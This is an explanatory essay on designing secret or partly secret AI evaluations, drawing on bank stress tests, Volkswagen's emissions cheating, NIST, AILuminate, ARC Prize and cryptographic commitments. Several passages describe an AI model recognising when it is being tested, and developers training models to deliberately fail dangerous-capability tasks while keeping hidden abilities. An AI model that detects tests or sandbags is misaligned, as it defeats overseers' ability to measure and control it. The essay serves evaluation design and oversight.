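Bank stress tests and vehicle emissions tests may be a better guide than student exams to how AI developers would respond to a published test. A large bank or car maker can pay specialists to study a government test for years, and may save billions of dollars by doing well on it. AI developers have similar resources, whereas most students can only study and buy practice material.

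### How a stress test sets a bank's capital

A bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose money. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to test whether the largest banks had enough capital to survive a severe recession.

The Fed writes a scenario that specifies, for example, how far unemployment rises and house prices fall. It then feeds the scenario and data on each bank's loans and investments into 21 linked models, which project the bank's income and losses over nine quarters. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how the result becomes a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

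buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Each term is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of these assets and a capital ratio of 12%. The models project that the ratio would fall to 9% in the recession, and the bank plans to pay dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is 3.5%, or $35 billion, on top of a basic minimum of 4.5%. If the models projected a fall to only 10%, the bank would need $10 billion less capital, which it could pay out to shareholders.

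The scenario in the Fed's stress test is like the questions in an AI test, and the Fed's models are like the scoring rules. For years the Fed published the scenario by 15 February but applied it to banks' balance sheets from the previous 31 December. Banks therefore saw the scenario too late to change the balance sheets being tested, and they never saw the full models.

### Why the Fed kept its models partly secret

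The Federal Reserve (2019) gave two main reasons for not publishing its models in full. One was that banks could game the tests. If the models treated all office loans in a city alike, but a bank knew that loans on older buildings failed twice as often, it could replace its safer loans with riskier ones that pay more interest without changing its projected losses. If several banks found the same gap, they would all hold the same risky loans and get into trouble together.

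The other reason was that banks might copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, creating what the Fed called a "model monoculture". Every bank would then miss any danger the Fed had missed. AI developers could create the same problem by replacing their own safety testing with a copy of a regulator's test.

In 2019 the Fed settled on partial disclosure. It published some of the important equations, the loss rates it projected for groups of similar loans, and portfolios of hypothetical loans with their projected losses, which banks could study as worked examples. Some commenters had asked the Fed to give banks extra information privately, but it refused because its practice was to tell banks only what it also told the public about the test.

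Secrecy has a drawback even if it prevents gaming. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, use a theoretical model to show that banks may avoid investments that would benefit society for fear of failing a test they don't understand. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be better, for example if capital shortfalls would do little damage.

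### The lawsuit and the new rules

On 23 December 2024, the Fed announced that it would propose publishing its models and scenarios for comment. Banking trade groups sued the Fed that month anyway, complaining that its models were opaque and its results volatile. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

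The Fed issued the proposal in October 2025 and published the models' equations, variables and coefficients with it. Under the proposal, the Fed would publish each year's scenario for comment before using it, and would have to answer comments on any important change to the models before making it. The Fed expected better feedback from academics, more public trust and easier planning for banks. It acknowledged the risks of gaming and monoculture but judged that the benefits justified them.

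The proposal included two defenses against gaming. The Fed would test balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December, so that banks would still see the scenario too late to adjust to it. For banks with large trading businesses, the Fed also applies a sudden hypothetical market crash to the positions they held on one particular day. It had always chosen a day between October and the start of March, and it proposed to choose from a full year instead, so a bank would have to look safe all year to be sure of looking safe on the chosen day.

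Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he objected that the Fed had published the models before asking whether it should, and could not take them back. He also expected the comments to push requirements down, because banks would object where the models overstated their losses but keep quiet where they understated them. AI developers would likewise have reason to keep quiet about faults in a test that made a dangerous model look safe.

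Barr's other main worry was that the test would become slow to change. In February 2026 the Fed kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider public comments on the models before calculating new buffers. Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), calling the delay the stagnation he had predicted.

The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six to one, with Barr opposed. According to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, they largely follow the proposal. The Fed will seek comments on the scenarios every year and, from 2028, average each bank's two latest results to set its buffer. It expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material change in their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will be tested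 against two hypothetical market crashes a year instead of one, and the larger loss will count. That makes it harder for a bank to arrange its positions to survive one particular kind of crash.

### Whether disclosure has changed banks' behavior

It is too early to tell whether the new disclosure has changed how much capital banks hold or what risks they take. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the June 2026 test produced the smallest fall in banks' total capital since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. But Barr had described the proposed 2026 scenario as mild by past standards, and a mild scenario could explain the small fall even if banks did not game the test.

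鲍 also reports that large banks then paid record amounts to shareholders. This fits Barr's warning that predictable tests would lead banks to hold less capital above the required level. The payouts could also reflect high profits or the Fed's proposals at the time to loosen other capital rules. The test results had not lowered any bank's buffer, because the Fed had frozen the buffers.

Barr calculated that the Fed's new models of credit, market and operational losses would have left banks' projected capital about $115 billion higher in the 2024 or 2025 test, which would lower their capital requirements. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to cancel most of this increase, though Barr doubted that the offset would last. The increase comes from changing the models rather than disclosing them, and the Fed could have made the same changes in secret. As Barr pointed out, the proposal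 did not estimate how much capital banks would save by gaming the test.

An older test provides better evidence about full disclosure. From 2002 to 2008, a federal agency tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed trillions of dollars of American mortgages. The law required the agency to publish its entire model. Both companies passed comfortably in all 24 quarters. But in September 2008 the government declared them insolvent, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

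Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that borrowers defaulted four to five times as often during the crisis as the published model predicted. The agency had estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, even though lending standards had changed. A regularly updated model that included borrowers' credit scores and similar information would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier. The scenario was also too mild, because it assumed that house prices would fall by 11% and they fell by 18%.

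This supports Barr's fear of stagnation more than his fear of gaming. Frame and colleagues suggest that the agency may have left the model unchanged partly because having to publish every change made updates cumbersome. They trace the failure to the old model and the mild scenario, and their explanation doesn't depend on either company having exploited the published equations. An AI regulator that had to consult the public before changing any task could end up with a similarly outdated test.

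### How Volkswagen's cars recognized a test

For decades, car regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car drove on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. They published the full test, including the car's speed at each second. The fixed procedure made results easy to compare, but it also made the test easy to recognize.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. The car is tested on rollers, where it can drive for many minutes without anybody steering. When the signals matched the official test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars released far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog.

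Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. One car also went to Seattle and back, a trip of almost 4,000 kilometers. In 2014 they reported these results for nitrogen oxides:

| Car | Emissions on the road, compared with the US limit of 0.043 grams per kilometer |
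|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. The BMW's result showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road, so the equipment and the routes were unlikely to be at fault.

The road results did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators then changed the laboratory test slightly by running its second part repeatedly. Emissions rose as the test continued, even though the pollution controls were warm enough to work. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

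An AI model could similarly detect a test from its general form, even if it had never seen the questions. Hiding the tasks would not prevent this if every test ran in the same unrealistic simulated network. Evaluators could easily copy California's approach of changing one feature of a familiar test and looking for a jump in the results.

### The European road test

Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. A car carrying portable measuring equipment drives for 90 to 120 minutes, with roughly equal distances in town, in the country and on motorways. The rules also limit the temperature, the altitude and how aggressively the driver may accelerate. These rules are public, but nobody knows in advance exactly what traffic, weather and hills a car will meet.

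Regulators allowed a margin because conditions vary. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometer, and at first a car could emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. From 2020, new models could emit 1.43 times the limit, or about 114 milligrams. Some allowance was reasonable because portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's, though critics saw the margin as a weaker limit. An AI tester that uses different tasks each time also needs a margin, because the score depends partly on which tasks happen to be chosen.

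A variable test still has boundaries that a company can exploit. Volkswagen's later software update for some older cars kept part of the pollution controls fully active only between 15°C and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 meters. The EU's highest court ruled against this design in 2022. A car like that might fail a winter road test, because the rules allow testing down to −7°C. But a maker could build a car that stayed clean only down to −7°C, and no test within the rules would expose it.

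### Secret procedures and unpredictable instances

A test's procedure is the set of rules for running and scoring it, and an instance is one particular run, with its own route or questions. Volkswagen's software depended on the exact instance being known in advance. European regulators made the instance unpredictable and left the procedure public.

| Test | What the company knows in advance | What it does not know |
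|---|---|---|
| Laboratory emissions test | The rules and the exact sequence of speeds | Nothing important |
| European road test | The rules, the limits and the permitted conditions | The traffic, the weather and the exact trip |
| Fed stress test before October 2025 | The general method | Many details of the models, and the scenario until after the balance-sheet date |
| Fed stress test as proposed in October 2025 | The full models and the guides for writing scenarios | The scenario until after the balance-sheet date, and the day of the market crash |

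The Fed has therefore moved part of the way from keeping its procedure secret to using a scenario that banks can't predict. But the new guides make the scenario easier to predict, because they limit how much it can vary from year to year. Barr argued that this would help banks game the test and make it worse at probing unusual risks. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected on similar grounds to a proposal that would make a bank's requirement more certain from year to year. Banking Dive quoted her as saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide".

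Making test instances unpredictable has two advantages over keeping the procedure secret. First, a leak does less harm. A car maker that learned the route of last month's test trip would gain little for the next one, while a bank that obtained the Fed's secret models could have used them until the Fed replaced them. Second, outsiders can check the test. The researchers in West Virginia knew the legal limit and could measure emissions themselves without anyone's permission, but nobody outside the US government could run a similar check with its classified AI benchmark.

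### Fresh AI tasks from a published template

An AI tester could copy the road test by publishing a template and generating new tasks from it for each model. A template for the cyber test might combine 20 kinds of software flaw, 50 programs and 30 network layouts, which gives 30,000 possible tasks. On the day of the test, a computer would draw 1,000 of them, set up the simulated machines and hide a new secret string in each.

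The developer could not lower its model's score by training it to fail 30 known tasks, because it would not know which tasks the test would use. Critics could generate tasks of their own, look for impossible ones and try to fool the grader. An easy first check would be to run an agent that does nothing. After each test, the tester could publish the 1,000 tasks and use new ones next time.

The developer could also generate thousands of practice tasks, and the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues suggests that this can raise scores on unseen questions too. New questions are therefore a weak defense when they all follow the same pattern. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer could train its model to fail tasks involving any of the 20 kinds of flaw while leaving it able to exploit a 21st.

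Practicing for the road test does less to distort its results because the test closely resembles the driving the public cares about. A car that keeps its emissions low on every permitted trip will also keep them low in most ordinary driving. A template for AI tasks works equally well only if it covers most of the real danger, which is difficult because attackers look for flaws that nobody thought to include.

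The other difficulty is the work needed to make new tests. Another road trip takes a driver, some fuel and a couple of hours, and the equipment measures pollution directly, so the test doesn't need an answer key, which could contain errors. Computers can generate and check some AI tasks nearly as easily, including arithmetic, many programming exercises and simple cyberattacks. But a person has to write and check a good question about laboratory biology or research mathematics. If each one takes an expert two days, a new set of 1,000 takes 2,000 working days, or nearly nine years for one person. New questions also bring new mistakes, as FrontierMath's did even though experts had vetted them.

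A tester that can't afford to write new tasks for every test could write a large pool once and draw from it at random. This works for a while. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 tasks, each test uses 1,000, and the developer keeps a copy of every task its models receive. After *n* tests, the developer will on average have seen 1 − 0.9^*n* of the pool, which is 52% after seven tests and 90% after 22. A developer that tests several versions of each model could reach 90% within a year or two, so the tester would have to keep replacing old tasks or stop the developer from keeping copies.

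## Test data held by a regulator, auditor or other custodian

A tester can keep the test tasks on its own machines and run the model there, so the tasks never reach the developer's computers and the developer can't copy them. This is one of five main arrangements that lie between publishing a test and keeping it completely secret, and many testers combine several of them.

| Arrangement | What happens to the test items | Whom outsiders have to trust |
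|---|---|---|
| Sequestered data | They stay with the tester, and developers bring their models to them | The tester, to label and score everything correctly |
| Deposit with a regulator | An agency holds a full copy and opens it only under agreed conditions | The agency, to guard the copy and to open it when it should |
| Auditor-only access | A named reviewer inspects them in confidence | The reviewer, and whoever chose her |
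| Public sample, private remainder | Everyone sees some, and the tester scores models on the rest | The tester, to describe honestly how the two parts differ |
| Delayed release | Everyone sees them once they are out of use | The tester, until the release date |

### Bringing the model to the data

NIST tests face recognition software on sequestered photos, which developers never see. A developer trains its software on its own photos and sends NIST the finished program. NIST first runs the program on validation images to check that it gives the same output as on the developer's machines, then runs it on the sequestered photos. The program may not learn from those photos or contact any other computer. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, warn that if NIST catches a program trying to reach a server, it will stop all tests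 for that organization and delete its reports.

Each developer may submit one program every four months, partly to limit how quickly it can tune its software to the test. Collecting 30 scores would take nearly ten years, so an attack that combines many scores is hardly practical. NIST also makes it harder to get around the limit with extra accounts. It requires an organizational email address and a substantial web presence, and its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) rules out anonymous entries.

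Keeping test data secret also allows tests on data that nobody could publish. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) lists child exploitation photos among the six kinds of image that NIST used. Grother and colleagues remind developers that possessing such images is illegal in most jurisdictions.

The public pays for NIST's staff and computers, and every developer depends on NIST's schedule. Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* links to a report that NIST had put its face and iris tests on hold for a system upgrade. Nobody else could run the same tests in the meantime because only NIST had the photos. Mistakes in the data are also hard to find. If NIST labeled two photos of one person as two different people, accurate software would lose points and its developer could not find out why.

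The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American collaboration, collects medical scans for AI research and withholds some of them for testing. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* describes an algorithm that sets aside about 20% of each new batch. Developers can train on the open part, and MIDRC tests their software on relevant scans from the sequestered part. A patient's new scans go into the same part as their earlier ones, because software could otherwise score well by recognizing a patient from its training data. The algorithm also balances the two parts by age, sex, race and ethnicity, so a low score on the sequestered part is unlikely to be due only to differences between the patients.

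Sequestering scans leaves researchers with a fifth fewer patients for training. The sequestered scans also come from the same sources as the open ones, so software could do well on both and still fail at a hospital with different scanners.

A face recognition program is small enough to send to NIST, but a leading language model is harder to send because it may need a whole cluster of chips and its weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site evaluations but consider them unfeasible at present. Most outside testers therefore send their questions to the developer's servers. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI reasoning with puzzles and games, makes companies agree to keep none of the data. It still calls the tasks it sends them "semi-private" because it accepts that some may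 leak over time, and it keeps a separate private set for its own competition.

### Deposit with a regulator

Suppose the tester in the cyber example gives a government agency a copy of its 1,000 tasks, with the answer keys, simulated computers, grading software and transcripts. They agree that the agency may open the copy if the developer disputes its score, someone reports a fault, or the tester goes out of business. This arrangement is called escrow. If the developer later claims that the grader wrongly passed 40 attempts, the agency can rerun the grader on the transcripts and announce whether the claim is right, without disclosing any of the tasks.

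The EU's Code of Practice allows a limited version of a regulator holding test data, since developers can show that their results are reproducible by giving the AI Office adequate amounts of test data and code.

A deposit costs the tester very little, but the agency has to pay for secure storage and for staff who can still run the simulated computers years later. The agency also becomes an attractive target, because a thief who broke into a store of 50 tests could spoil all of them at once.

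The most likely failure is that nobody ever opens the deposit. If a dangerous model passes a safety test because some tasks were impossible to complete, the developer has no reason to complain and the tester may not know. The agency could open a few deposits at random each year to look for such flaws. A tester could also deposit a corrected version of the test instead of the one it ran, but a cryptographic fingerprint of the files taken before the test would expose the change.

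### Auditor-only access

An auditor examines the test without waiting for a dispute. The tester and the developer could agree on a reviewer, much as Detroit Edison offered to show its aptitude tests to a psychologist acting for the union. The reviewer would sign a confidentiality agreement, work through the tasks, try to fool the grader, read some transcripts, and publish a report on any faults in the test.

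*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists precautions that other industries take when outsiders see confidential material, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file a visitor opens, and reading rooms on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues want to protect AI companies' secrets from evaluators, but a tester could use the same precautions to protect its test items from auditors.

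The main burden is the auditor's time. If she needs half an hour for each task, all 1,000 will take 500 hours, or about three months. A random sample of 140, enough for a rough estimate of the fault rate, would take her about nine working days. She must draw the sample herself, or the tester could give her its best tasks.

An audit can fail because the auditor lacks the right skills, or because she sees the questions but not the grading software. She also learns what is in the test, and if a developer later hires her, her confidentiality agreement may be the only thing keeping the contents secret.

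### A public sample and a private remainder

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, runs AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Its suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as it needed, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, and the consortium divided them into a public practice test and a hidden official test, each with 12,000 prompts per language.

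Developers can take the practice test as often as they like and see which prompts their system fails, but on the official test they receive only their grades. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the consortium balanced the two sets of prompts so that a system should score about the same on both. A developer whose official grade differs greatly from its practice grade can ask MLCommons to investigate, but cannot see the prompts it failed.

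This balance makes the practice test useful but also makes the official test easier to prepare for. MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice prompts. If a developer trained on them anyway, both grades might rise, as the scores on both halves of a reasoning test did in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment.

ARC Prize believes something similar happened to its first two tests, which used colored-grid puzzles. The private puzzles were much like the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on its third test, argues that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on enough similar puzzles to cover most of what the private set might contain. As evidence, it quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colors, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. This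 is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much that training raised its score.

For the third test, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. It also made a smaller share of the test public, with 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private, whereas the second test had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

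Before releasing the games, the foundation hired researchers to write software that helps a model play three of them, then tested it on games the researchers had not seen. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one of these games and left it at 0% on another. Preparation for a few games therefore carried over to some new ones but not all, which is a reason to make the private games as varied as possible.

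The drawback is that a developer can no longer learn much from the public games about how its model will do on the private ones. The public games also give the tester less evidence about whether a developer has cheated.

### What a gap between the two scores can show

A tester with a public and a private test set can compare a model's scores on the two. If the model does much better on the public items, it may have trained on them. But chance also produces gaps, and when the private set is small, these are larger than most people expect.

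Suppose a test has 250 public and 50 private items, assigned at random, and a model scores about 25% overall. FrontierMath originally had about this many problems with solutions that OpenAI could see and problems held out from it. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)) = √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067

where *p* is the overall score and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items. Chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only about one time in 20. Here that is 13 percentage points, so the model would have to score about 27% on the public items and 14% on the private ones before chance became an unlikely explanation.

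A smaller gap does not clear the developer. If training had raised the public score by 10 points, this comparison would reveal it only about a third of the time.

| Public items | Private items | Gap needed when scores are near 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 13 points |
| 150 | 150 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 points |
| 12,000 | 12,000 | 1 point |

Adding public items hardly helps a tester catch cheating. With 50 private items, even a million public ones would only reduce the gap needed between public and private scores to 12 points. The tester has to enlarge the private set instead.

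The calculation also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. ARC Prize allows for differences in difficulty when it checks outside researchers' scores, accepting a score if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other on its first test, 3 on its second and 15 on its third. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and says models are expected to score lower on the public games. An outsider can't tell which is right without seeing the hidden games, and so can't tell which direction of gap is suspicious.

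ARC Prize also watches for a shrinking gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks. On a test where models usually do better on the public tasks, a shrinking gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

### Releasing items after use

With delayed release, a tester writes a set of items, uses it for a fixed period, and then publishes everything, including the models' answers. Outsiders can then find faults, and developers can practice on the old items. The tester has to keep paying for new ones. It may also be tempted to postpone the release, so it should announce the date in advance.

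Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, built a system around this idea called PeerBench, and have put a prototype online. It works as follows:

1. A contributor writes a test with software to score it, and a central server records a fingerprint of both so that the contributor can't change them later.
2. The contributor runs the test on every registered model and keeps the answers.
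3. At least three reviewers rate the test from −1 to 2. They see small random portions of it, as images they can't copy.
4. The server gives the test a weight that depends on its rating and on the contributor's reputation.
5. When newer tests replace it, the server publishes the test, the answers, the scores and the reviews, and never uses it for scoring again.

In the full design, contributors and reviewers would also put down a deposit and lose it if they cheated. A test's weight is 0.7 × *q* + 0.3 × *r*, or zero if that is negative, where *q* is the test's average rating and *r* is the contributor's reputation, capped at 2. A test rated 0 by reviewers therefore has a weight of 0.6 if its contributor has the highest reputation, close to the 0.7 for a test rated 1 whose contributor has no reputation.

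The rule for judging reviewers is a more serious weakness. Their reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and they can see one another's reviews of the same test. A reviewer who is the only one to notice a wrong answer, as Daniel Lowen was with the pyramids, would lose reputation for giving the test a low rating. Outsiders may still find the mistake once the test is published, but by then it will have affected models' scores.

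Wohnig and colleagues also describe a conflict between fairness and speed. The fairest test would be written before any models came out, given to all of them at once, and then thrown away. But a company with a new model would have to wait for the next test date. The prototype instead scores a new model immediately on the tests in use, even though its developer may have saved the prompts when an earlier model was tested. The score becomes reliable only after fresh tests have replaced the ones in use. That is acceptable for a public ranking but much less so for a safety decision, which may have to rely on the first score.

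Delayed release does not work for test items that stay dangerous after the test is retired, so only a regulator or an auditor could check them.

### Publishing the design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design, an approach that could apply whichever custodian holds the items. They also want testers to hide the scoring thresholds and replace the questions regularly.

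One objection is that a design document cannot reveal a faulty item, as FrontierMath's expert-vetted problems showed. Truong and colleagues partly concede this when they note that outsiders cannot verify the results on Scale AI's private leaderboards or analyze errors on particular questions.

However, a design document can reveal a fault that affects the whole test. Wohnig and colleagues criticize Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that a chosen group of models had failed. This selection rule puts those models at a disadvantage against any new model of equal ability, and a reader can see the problem from the rule alone.

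A tester can also publish the checks it ran on every item. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each of its games and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. It also ran up to a million random moves on each game and required that no level after the first could be won by luck. If the foundation did what it describes, none of its hidden games is impossible and hardly any can be won by accident. The cyber tester could report that a human expert completed every task and an agent that did nothing completed none. Such checks would not catch every fault, but they would have caught the impossible requests in τ-bench.

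Publishing the design also lets readers notice when a tester's descriptions conflict. AILuminate has a free demonstration version with 1,200 prompts. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes these as a sample of the official test, which would mean that a tenth of the hidden prompts were public. But the consortium's FAQ describes them as a sample of the practice test. The first description is probably a mistake, but it is worth correcting.

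In 2026, Canada's AI safety institute gave similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of ISED, the country's industry department. The post recommends openness by default, with evaluators publishing the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. It says they should withhold dangerous material, details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, and test items that developers could train on. It also recommends withholding a large share of the items, because developers can use the published ones to generate more training data.

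The Canadian post also distinguishes three audiences. The public receives enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material, and developers may need detailed findings to fix their models. Sharing detailed findings with developers works well for a flaw in a model's safeguards, but it is riskier for a test of dangerous capabilities because it would make a superficial fix easier.

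The Canadian institute and Truong and colleagues disagree about whether to publish scoring rules. In its post, the institute asks evaluators to publish the formula or code for the score and the instructions they give to human or AI graders. Truong and colleagues treat the rules for marking answers and combining scores as content, which a tester should hide. MLCommons follows their approach and keeps its grading model secret. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general rules and hide the checks that belong to a single item. Readers could then notice, for example, that an agent can pass by changing nothing, but a developer could not learn the vocal ranges that a hidden check requires in a piece of music.

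The testing method also needs to be public, because it can change the result more than the choice of items does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's standard software, which let the model carry forward only its own notes. Astra scored up to 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning.

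The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is aimed at outside evaluators who use tests other people wrote. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Canada. *Best Practice* notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces contamination, but it also tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible. An evaluator using somebody else's secret test may be unable to do that, and would then have to rely on the test maker or an auditor. The guidance covers automatically graded tests of what models can do and leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, so it would be only a partial guide for the cyber tester.

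### Who audits the custodian

All of these arrangements move trust from the developer to somebody else, who may also have a reason to be lenient, most obviously money. In November 2025, ARC Prize announced that five AI companies were funding its third test, which it uses to judge AI companies' models. ARC Prize names its donors and gives them no access to hidden tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a company, such as shares or a job offer, take no part in decisions about testing it. ARC Prize must publish results within 30 days of a model's release, even if a sponsor would prefer to wait.

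These are good rules, but somebody has to check that the custodian follows them. ARC Prize appointed a panel of academics to audit its testing. Under the current policy, the panel does a high-level review that doesn't cover every result. The policy also limits the cost of any semi-private test run to $10,000, yet all 12 results ARC Prize reported for Astra cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. The overspending was harmless, and ARC Prize published the costs itself, but outsiders would have had no way to notice if it had broken a rule about who could see the hidden games.

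MLCommons has a different conflict of interest, because employees of AI companies help to develop AILuminate. It responds that its directors have a legal duty to the organization, that the process is open, and that several independent suppliers write the prompts. It also believes that companies have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. This is its weakest argument, because a company about to launch a product may care more about this month's grade than about the long term. MLCommons could strengthen its case by publishing a list of everyone who has seen the hidden prompts and who employs them.

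A custodian can also lose its independence through the terms on which it gets access to models. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo and AISI, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If a developer decides how long each tester gets, testers may worry that an unwelcome report will cost them time with the next model. To make the terms easier to compare, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

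| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal workings, with substantial information about it | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Examine and retrain the model freely, with comprehensive information about it | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the test |

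The cyber test would need AL3 because the release depends on that test. Deeper access is especially useful when the developer wants a low score. If the developer has trained its model to fail anything that looks like a test, secret tasks alone won't expose the deception, but an evaluator who can retrain the model may be able to restore the hidden ability. An evaluator with such access could also leak the developer's secrets or carry knowledge from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can probably control these risks.

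Tlaie and Farrell recommend that national bodies, such as AI safety institutes, certify or accredit outside evaluators. An accreditor could check a custodian's funding, staff and security, and rerun a random sample of its past results. But the Canadian post suggests that the same institutes are well placed to hold secret test data themselves. An institute that did both would be inspecting its own work, so a government that wanted independent checks would have to give one job to another body.

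## Proving a test result without showing the test

An auditor or a national institute can keep a test secret, but outsiders then have to trust the tester. Cryptography and specialized chips can replace some of that trust with evidence that anyone can check, such as proof that the tester did not change its questions or that a particular model earned a particular score. They help much less in showing that the questions were good.

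### What each side wants to hide

In the cyber example, the developer may refuse to hand over its model, and the tester may refuse to hand over its 1,000 tasks. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, meaning that each side needs information the other wants to keep private. The developer may not care about the tasks themselves, but it wants to know that the tester is staying within the agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to read what the tester sends.

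At present, the developer's privacy usually takes priority over the tester's, because outside testers depend on voluntary agreements and a developer can refuse terms it dislikes. Bucknall and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone could verify a developer's promise to retain no data, and they knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a company is not logging a tester's prompts.

Hiding a test from the developer can also make the test worse. After the evaluation group ARC (now METR) tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic realized it could have helped ARC find more worrying behavior if it had known more about the audit. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they think testers could gain many of the same benefits by learning more about the model, without showing the developer the test.

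### A fingerprint published before the test

A commitment is the simplest of the cryptographic methods and requires the least computation. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

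The cyber tester would take four steps:

1. It puts the tasks, the answer keys, the grading software and the threshold of 400 into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. Before the test, it publishes the file's fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date.
3. It tests the model and reports the score of 430.
4. Later, it gives the file to an auditor, a court or the public, who can recompute the fingerprint and compare.

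The random number prevents people from guessing the answer behind a fingerprint. If the tester fingerprinted a single yes-or-no answer without it, anybody could compute the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and see which matched.

A match proves that the tester has not changed the file since publishing the fingerprint, so the tester can't lower the threshold after seeing the score or replace faulty tasks before an audit. But it doesn't prove that the tester used this file on the model or that the tasks are good, since a file full of impossible tasks also has a valid fingerprint. A dishonest tester could also publish the fingerprints of ten tests and later reveal only the one whose result it liked, so readers need to know how many it published.

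### Opening a few items at random

If the whole file has a single fingerprint, an auditor needs the whole file to check anything. A tree of fingerprints, called a Merkle tree, lets her check a few tasks without seeing the rest. The tester adds a separate random number to each of the 1,000 tasks and takes a fingerprint of each result. It adds 24 blank entries to make 1,024, joins the fingerprints in pairs, and takes the fingerprint of each pair, which leaves 512. After ten rounds, one fingerprint remains, called the root, and the tester publishes it.

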